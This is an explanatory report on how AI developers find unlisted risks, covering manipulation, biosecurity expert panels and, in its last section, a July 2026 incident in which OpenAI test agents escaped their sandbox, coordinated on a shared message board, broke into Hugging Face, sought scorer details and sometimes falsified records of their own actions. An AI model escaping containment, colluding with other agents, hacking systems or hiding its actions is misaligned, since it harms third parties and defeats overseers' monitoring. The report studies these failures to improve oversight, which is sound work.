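OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside the first in May 2026. It sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, mainly under the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers the Code's four risks, so harmful manipulation is on the list again. OpenAI's own criteria have not changed, and persuasion is still missing from the Preparedness Framework, so the law seems to be the reason the category returned.

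The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In the vaccine example, the chatbot would have to dissuade just over 50,000 people to reach the threshold, compared with two million before. It is unclear whether months of conversations would count as one incident.

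The company treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those and describes three tiers of ability for each. For manipulation, it gives no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It believes monitoring models after release, rather than testing them beforehand, may be the best way to address manipulation risks.

There is a good argument for this when the danger is an influence campaign. A campaign may consist of thousands of posts that each look ordinary, and testing the model cannot reveal who will write them or why. Investigators who can see the accounts may notice the pattern, as Anthropic's did with espionage. Google's studies examine only what happens when the model itself tries to manipulate the person it is talking to, so the two companies are partly studying different risks under the same name.

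Monitoring is a weaker safeguard when a chatbot manipulates its own users, because it starts only after people are exposed, and someone who has been successfully manipulated has no reason to complain. The users who rated GPT-4o's flattery highly were an example. Experiments before release can compare people who talked to the model with people who did not, which a company cannot do from its logs.

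The EU Code's requirements also appear to exceed what OpenAI describes, because they include tests and measurable tiers for all four of the Code's listed risks. But OpenAI's document is only a public summary, and the AI Office may have seen more detail.

### Looking for risks that are not on the list

Manipulation at least had a name. A company also needs some way to find risks that nobody has proposed as a category, and people outside the company who can tell it what it has overlooked. The current frameworks are rather vague about both:

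| Framework | Finding unlisted risks | Consulting outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Reviews its categories periodically or after learning something significant | May ask for independent expert opinions; uses outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Draws on research, market analyses, monitoring and incidents; reassesses the framework at least once a year | "May solicit" input from experts and other stakeholders |
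| Google, April 2026 | Continues to assess whether other areas could produce significant or severe risks; reviews the framework at least once a year | Involves them "where required or appropriate" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Updates its policy as it learns more about AI's abilities and risks | Aims to have independent reviewers for its risk reports |

Google comes closest to an explicit search for new risks, but it does not say who carries it out or how. OpenAI's governance framework lists good sources, many of them the same as the Code's, but does not assign anyone to search them for new risks. In 2023, OpenAI had described this search as a separate piece of work.

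OpenAI's wording, "may solicit", allows the company to consult nobody. The Code normally requires independent evaluators for each systemic risk, so OpenAI has less freedom in Europe than this wording suggests. The Preparedness Framework recognises that experts on a particular harm "may not necessarily be AI experts", but OpenAI invites them to comment on evidence about a planned release, after it has decided which risks to gather evidence on.

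Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the firmest language on outside review. Anthropic promises that once its models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will submit its risk reports to at least one reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". The reviewer would judge Anthropic's case about the risks in its reports rather than search for new ones.

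Anthropic's policy has no category for manipulating the public. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. The company limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. The company uses separate documents where the law requires more.

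### How twelve companies scored

This vagueness is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. One researcher first assessed each framework in most areas, and others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

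The median score was 18% overall and 16% for risk identification. OpenAI did best on risk identification, with 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver did worst, with 7% each. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 47% for risk identification.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk before release, through open-ended testing or an equivalent. A score of 10% means a framework barely addresses the subject. Amazon and G42, for example, indicated that their testing might turn up new risks, but neither described a process for finding them.

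Meta and Cohere did better on a separate criterion, which covered the search for new risks after release. Each scored 50%. Meta earned its score for its periodic exercises and workshops on possible threats, and it also committed to designing new tests for any threat they identified. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

Companies were also poor at explaining why they had left a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for this. Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria for including a risk, but noted that neither explained why the excluded risks did not meet those criteria. An outsider who disagreed with leaving out persuasion would therefore not have known which part of the reasoning to dispute.

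The scores measure how far each company is from an ideal that SaferAI helped to define, and no company comes near it. The study discloses that SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third overall. The finding on new risks depends less on these choices than the overall ranking does, because the documents contain almost nothing on the subject.

### Whether the documents match the practice

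Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than its published framework describes, or less. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which had committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

Google DeepMind's framework scored no more than 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Yet the company's researchers had studied how AI manipulates people and published a classification of the mechanisms in 2024, and manipulation became a formal risk category the following year. That is roughly how a good process would work, but it seems to have depended on a research team that was already interested in the subject. Nothing in the framework would make the same thing happen for the next risk.

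By contrast, OpenAI's written process did not help the company recognise a new harm. Its promise to look for unknown unknowns was still in force in March 2025, when it began to receive the delighted emails that were an early sign of ChatGPT users' delusions. The promise covered only catastrophic risks, so OpenAI may not have broken it.

Three of the leading companies have also changed their documents since SaferAI scored them. Google issued its current version in April 2026, with more detail on how it identifies risks. Its statement that it continues to look for other risk areas might earn a little more credit, but it still doesn't describe a procedure for doing so. OpenAI added its governance framework in May and still uses the Preparedness Framework.

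Anthropic has changed its policy the most. SaferAI scored version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, and four smaller revisions had followed by July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

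Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has also added regular risk reports and public safety goals. SaferAI's method would probably mark the policy down for the weaker commitments and up for the reports, but neither change would much affect its score on finding new risks.

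## Biological weapons risk: testing whether the experts are good enough

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree about whether to track manipulation, but all three track the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers have sought more outside expertise on this risk than on any other, so it is the best example of how a company can find out that its experts are not good enough. Virologists have scored lower than AI models on a test of their own subject, and a group of them badly misjudged how well beginners would do in a laboratory.

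### What AI staff cannot judge alone

An AI researcher can count how many biology questions a model answers correctly, but usually cannot tell whether the answers would help somebody cause an outbreak. That takes at least four kinds of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Virology | Whether the model's advice is correct, and whether it goes beyond the textbooks |
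| Laboratory practice | Whether a beginner could follow the advice, and where attempts usually fail |
| Weapons history | Which obstacles stopped earlier groups and state programmes |
| Intelligence | Who is trying to get such weapons, and what skills and money they have |

Few people have more than one or two of these kinds of expertise. A virologist may know nothing about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s. Its attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths, although it later killed people with a nerve agent. A historian of the cult would ask whether a chatbot could have removed the obstacles the cult faced, which is a better question than whether the chatbot knows a lot of biology.

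Some laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. For example, an experienced biologist can often see at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Written tests measure this kind of knowledge poorly, and experts may forget how long it took them to learn it.

Some of the knowledge needed to assess AI risks is classified, and a company's staff cannot write a good test if they are not allowed to know the right answers. This is why OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear threats on its own and plans to consult national security bodies about how to assess them.

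Partnerships with governments are one way round this. Specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting in 2024. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones on topics such as power stations or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and reported in August 2025 that it had sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

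The company could therefore use the government's knowledge without learning the secrets behind it. But it had to take the list largely on trust, and outsiders can check even less. A government partner cannot supply all the knowledge relevant to biological weapons, because much of it is in universities and hospitals, but it may be the only source of intelligence about who is trying to get such weapons.

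### When to bring in outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the companies' information-sharing agreement, has described how its members use third-party assessors. It regards them as a complement to internal testing, and considers them particularly useful when:

- a model is close to a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards, or has reached it;
- the company is introducing a new kind of safeguard;
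- the subject is so specialised or secret that the company lacks the data or expertise to test it;
- the company's own result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit, so that somebody should repeat the test.

The qualities an assessor needs depend on the job. Assessors who confirm a company's work may re-run its tests or check whether its conclusions follow from them, which takes strong analytical skills. For example, a biologist might check whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Assessors who test how robust the company's conclusions are should use methods different from the company's and be independent enough to challenge its assumptions. Assessors who supply missing knowledge need deep expertise and credibility in the field.

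For all three jobs, the Forum looks for rigorous methods, expertise in the relevant risk, suitable access to the model and its documentation, and the ability to keep sensitive information secure. It acknowledges that few people have both deep knowledge of a field and skill in testing AI.

These criteria are sensible but voluntary, and a company has to know what expertise it lacks before it can apply them. Like the EU Code's list of qualifications, they also omit whether an assessor's earlier judgements proved right, and the evidence from biology suggests this matters.

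### A test of virologists and models

In April 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the test's makers, says that 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. Many questions came from practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and many include an image. The team wanted questions that a web search would not easily answer. Virologists reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out openly hazardous material.

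For comparison, the team tested each expert on questions from their own specialism that the expert had not helped to write or review. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of them, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026).

Strict marking helps explain why specialists scored only 22%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a format in which each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has seven statements and a person's mistakes on them are independent. Someone who judges 81% of statements correctly gets the whole question right 0.81⁷ = 23% of the time, while someone who judges 91% correctly does so 52% of the time. A large gap in scores can therefore come from a much smaller gap in knowledge.

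The best models have since moved further ahead:

| Version of the test | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All 322 questions | 22.1% | o3, 2025: 43.8%; GPT-5.5, April 2026: 52.0% |
| Revised test, 107 questions without images | 21.1% | Best of 13 open-weight models, November 2026: 56.4% |

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed every specialist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of the organisation's four knowledge tests, OpenAI's next model outperformed every model it had previously tested.

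The scores in the table's two rows come from different questions, so they are not directly comparable. But the second row is important because people can run open-weight models without being monitored. Reflection AI's own open model, Beam, scored 52%.

### Choosing judges when the model scores higher

A specialist who knows less than the model can still judge some of its work. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, especially when several people check it together. Virologists wrote and reviewed the test's answers, so as a group they knew things most of them did not know individually. A company should therefore rely on panels that discuss difficult answers rather than on one expert.

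Organisations should stop using average expert performance as a safety limit. AI Frontiers warned that some companies' thresholds had become so high that a virologist, whose skills could certainly cause harm, might count as "not concerning enough". Knowledge tests also become less useful once most models do well on them. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most published multiple-choice biorisk tests had quickly reached that point.

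Experts are most useful as judges when they know something that the model could not have read. Three SecureBio biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. They gave it a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study. The model could not simply have remembered the study, so this is better evidence than a polished answer to a familiar question. The biologists could judge how well it reasoned because they already knew how the research had continued.

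But the model often refused to discuss two of the experts' specialisms in depth, so the experts could not tell how much it knew about those subjects. Choosing the right experts is of limited use unless they can test a version of the model that will answer their questions.

Another option is to use models as judges. Reflection AI had a jury of three models mark the written answers in another biology test, and all three were among the 13 models it was comparing. The virology test avoided this problem because it has a fixed answer key. But if specialists cannot reliably mark the hardest answers and the other available judges are similar models, a company may not notice mistakes that the models share.

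Credentials do not solve the problem either. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) defines a biology expert as somebody with a relevant PhD and at least a year of laboratory work. Many of the people the models outscored would presumably qualify. The definition was meant for setting a human baseline, and meeting it does not show that somebody can judge what a model would enable other people to do.

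### What beginners did in a laboratory

An experiment can answer that question more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions.

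The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step.

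Results on computer-based tasks had been very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices and found that those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a physical skill by watching someone do it.

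The trial cannot show that AI makes no difference. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Companies have also released much stronger models since the trial.

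Two smaller laboratory trials from 2025 add little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that one, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI helped, and the other, with ten, found a trend in favour of AI.

### What the experts had predicted

Before the Boston results were known, 77 people forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. These were the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

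| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If those 15 places had been assigned at random, the chance of no virologist getting one would have been about 1.5%. This is less striking than it seems because all 12 questions concerned one trial, so anyone who overestimated the beginners in general would have done badly on most of them.

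The virologists mainly misjudged how hard the work is for beginners. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues later estimated the effect on the core tasks at 1.32 times, with a very wide range. The virologists may therefore have judged the effect of AI better than anyone else. A company that wanted to know how likely novices are to succeed without AI might do better to ask people who teach first-year laboratory classes.

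By contrast, experts had underestimated how well models would do on a written test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the virology test only after 2030. The model o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The same experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI had already done that, so by their reasoning the risk was about 1.5%. The median forecast in the survey for the Boston trial, which had a different mix of participants, was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned the results. Some of them may not have known about o3's score, or may have decided that the test mattered less than they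 had thought.

### Scoring the experts

These surveys show that a company can test its experts much as it tests its models. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. Engineers and scientists have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert first answers calibration questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. For example, before a study's results are public, the organisers could ask how many of 100 beginners completed a laboratory task in eight weeks.

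The calibration score measures whether the ranges are honest. Suppose an expert gives ten 90% ranges and only five contain the truth. A well-calibrated expert would expect about nine. Assuming the questions are independent, the chance that such an expert would get five or fewer is:

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.0016

A well-calibrated expert would therefore do this badly about 0.16% of the time, or once in 600 attempts. The full method also checks whether the true values fall above or below the middle estimates as often as they should, so it penalises experts who always guess too high.

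Cooke's method scores experts on informativeness as well as calibration, because an expert can avoid being wrong by giving a range too wide to be useful, such as saying that between 0% and 100% of beginners will succeed. Narrower ranges score higher on informativeness. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

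Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. The scores in this example are invented:

| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Final weight | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 77% | 10% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 23% | 30% |
| C | 0.0016 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 0 (below the cut-off) | 80% |

A simple average of the three estimates is 40%, but the weighted average is about 15%. Expert C gave the most precise answers and might well have sounded the most convincing in a meeting.

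No AI developer appears to have published scores like these for its biology experts, and OpenAI's governance framework does not mention weighting experts by their record. The ranking by Parry and colleagues is the closest example, but it was part of a research study and was not used to decide anything about a model. Scoring the panels behind the surveys of AI risk would also have made it possible to check whether their members had good judgement, not only whether they came from the right fields.

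### Too few questions with known answers

The main objection is that good calibration questions are scarce for unprecedented events. Nobody has a record of predicting epidemics that terrorists caused with the help of AI, because there have been none. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, one would happen about once in 333 years, so waiting for outcomes would not show which expert was right.

Questions about related subjects can fill only part of the gap. An expert who predicts laboratory trials well may know nothing about terrorists' intentions. It would be safer to divide the risk into parts, such as whether a beginner can complete a step and whether anybody is trying to. An expert's score would then apply only to the part that the questions covered. Intelligence analysts could be scored on their own subject, although the answers might have to stay secret.

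Small sets of questions also make it hard to tell experts apart. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get eight or more out of ten right about 38% of the time, and so look well calibrated. A ten-question test is better at catching very overconfident experts than at ranking the rest.

Laboratory trials could supply more questions, because each one produces dozens of results that nobody knows beforehand. A company could ask its advisers to predict those results before publication. Collecting the predictions would cost little compared with the trial itself, and after a few trials the company would know more about its advisers than it could learn from their CVs.

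### When the experts cannot rule it out

A company still has to decide whether to release a model when its experts are uncertain. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that people using Opus 4 in a planning trial had scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. People using the less capable Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with its ordinary safeguards, had scored 1.70 times as high.

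The rule gives a company a reason to find better experts, because weak ones make it harder to rule out danger and so make a release harder. If the company instead needed proof of danger before it acted, weak experts would make a release easier, because they would find less. The rule also makes the company less dependent on having weighted its experts correctly. In the invented example, the probability is 15% or 40% depending on the weights. A company that adds safeguards above 5% would add them in either case, but one with a limit of 20% would have to get the weights right.

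But nobody can rule anything out completely, so the rule needs a number, or at least a shared understanding of how much doubt is enough. Otherwise a company can decide for itself when its doubts are small enough to ignore. Anthropic's recent decisions show how hard this can be. It distinguishes between a model that could help somebody with basic training make a known weapon and one that could replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept its existing biological safeguards on the publicly available version.

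MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on human testers, who may have included fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. A panel that small could easily have missed something, so under a "cannot rule out" standard, its size should be weighed as a reason for doubt alongside its members' conclusions.

Reflection AI used a different standard for Beam, asking whether the model added materially to the risk from comparable open models. In its trial, 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, half with Beam and half with a competing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The company acknowledged that the trial was small, but concluded that neither model offered beginners material help.

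Twenty people are too few to support that conclusion. If a model enabled one beginner in ten to write a workable plan, there would still be about a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten succeeded. Comparing each new model with its rivals also allows the overall risk to grow, since each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last. The "cannot rule out" rule would be most valuable for open models such as Beam, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

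## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: a risk recognised after the event

Biosecurity tests measure what a model could do for a person who wants to cause harm, and OpenAI tests hacking skills for much the same reason. In July 2026, during one of these tests, called ExploitGym, AI agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No person had told them to, so the harm came from the test itself rather than from someone misusing the models.

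In ExploitGym, each agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

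### Who noticed, and when

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to notice it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to separate real warnings from daily noise. The company shut the intruder out, reported the attack to law enforcement and told its users. It could see that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but did not know whose model they ran on.

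Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish studying an attack from planning one. The investigators then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, where the agents had by then gained control of some research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, and its investigators had also found an OpenAI server name.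 The companies realised they were investigating the same event, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI did not notice until after Hugging Face's post, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. The two accounts are compatible because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had no alert about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and learned of its role a week after the attack ended.

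OpenAI also notified the maker of the software the agents had exploited and the owners of other services where the agents had entered users' accounts. It briefed its Safety and Security Committee and told EU authorities.

### Ten weeks of earlier signs

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the trouble began in May. Agents in training had found that they could leave one another notes on a shared server that supplied software packages. The notes grew into a message board, and agents used it to pass on ways of reaching the internet. OpenAI gives this sequence:

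| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team sees an agent doing this and using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the server down; responders find that agents had taken administrator control | OpenAI takes the server offline, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks the known flaw |
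| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and get back onto the internet | None until 19 July |

The response on 5 July was competent by the usual standards of computer security. Staff found the weakness, closed it and told the software's maker. But they treated the server as the problem, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. A researcher who studies how models behave would probably have asked why the agents kept attacking the server and whether they would look for another way in.

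OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant. Someone at the company had seen the board in May, and other staff had seen it on 27 June. Knowledge was divided much as in the Whisper case, except that here everyone involved worked for one company.

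The on-call staff knew about both the message board and the probing, so missing information doesn't explain the decision on 27 June. They may have thought the behaviour was normal for a hacking test. A company that routinely asks agents to attack software needs a way to tell the attacks it ordered from those it didn't, because knowing that its agents are hacking something is no longer a useful warning.

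OpenAI had a tool for making that distinction: automated monitors that read the step-by-step reasoning models write while they work. It did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

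There was another sign in the test results. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents with no honest way to succeed kept trying for a very long time, and training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round broken tools. A list of the unsolved tasks would have been easy to produce before the test.

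### What researchers already knew

The general danger was familiar. Researchers have known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which AI systems earn high scores in ways their designers did not intend. The International AI Safety Report had warned in February about models finding loopholes in evaluations, and the AI Incident Database had reported a cluster of incidents involving agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat, and METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

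These warnings described single agents misbehaving, mostly with small consequences. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of agents carrying one out without authorisation. A developer that had read all the warnings could have expected cheating, and perhaps an escape, but not necessarily that hundreds of agents would share their discoveries.

The more practical failure was that nobody had turned the literature into a rule for staff on duty. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under a rule OpenAI has since written, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This works like the "cannot rule out" standard for biological risks, and it depends less on the person on call recognising something unfamiliar.

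OpenAI's release safeguards were also aimed at a different problem. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, OpenAI has since classified a later model, Astra, as the first to reach its critical level of cyber capability. That level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The research model behind the July attack had no such classification.

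### Choosing METR to investigate

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent account of the agents' behaviour. Redwood studies how to keep AI models under control, and METR had just published a proposal for investigations of this kind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits.

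METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the team read came from 7 July or later.

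METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others, and said it had noted in the report any removal of important information.

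METR's findings depended heavily on which records OpenAI gave it. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method was likely to miss agents that had used the message board for something else. METR pointed out the gaps, and on its third visit it received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the main board. To check this set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. An outside assessor can seldom verify everything a company hands over, but this kind of check takes little work and catches a badly chosen sample.

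### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the other 500 or so had finished their runs before it started. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

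OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they went looking for information about how the scorer worked. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have prevented the attack, but letting agents get credit for reporting that a task was impossible might have.

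The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it in small and obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler cases, which are harder to find.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large part of the data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with an innocent description. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it.

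It would have been useful for a model from another developer to read the transcripts as well, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential material to a competitor. The counts of agents and messages are the easiest to check, the anecdotes are the hardest, and the account of what the agents were trying to do is in between.

### What METR could not examine

The remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problem. METR could not question the research model directly because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The sightings in May fell outside the agreed dates, so the only explanation of why OpenAI missed the early signs came from OpenAI.

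METR was a good choice for the questions it had to answer. Its staff had studied this kind of behaviour for years, and few people outside the developers could have made sense of the transcripts in six days. Somebody examining why the on-call staff let the test continue would need other skills, such as experience of investigating industrial accidents, as well as the power to interview managers.

The investigators also wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the report, although they stood by its conclusions. Any assessor that depends on being invited has to consider future invitations, even if its staff are honest. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter wanted access like that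 of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and thought that laws should require it after serious incidents.

### Similar events elsewhere

More cases appeared within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The disclosures came so soon after July that the companies had presumably searched records they already held.

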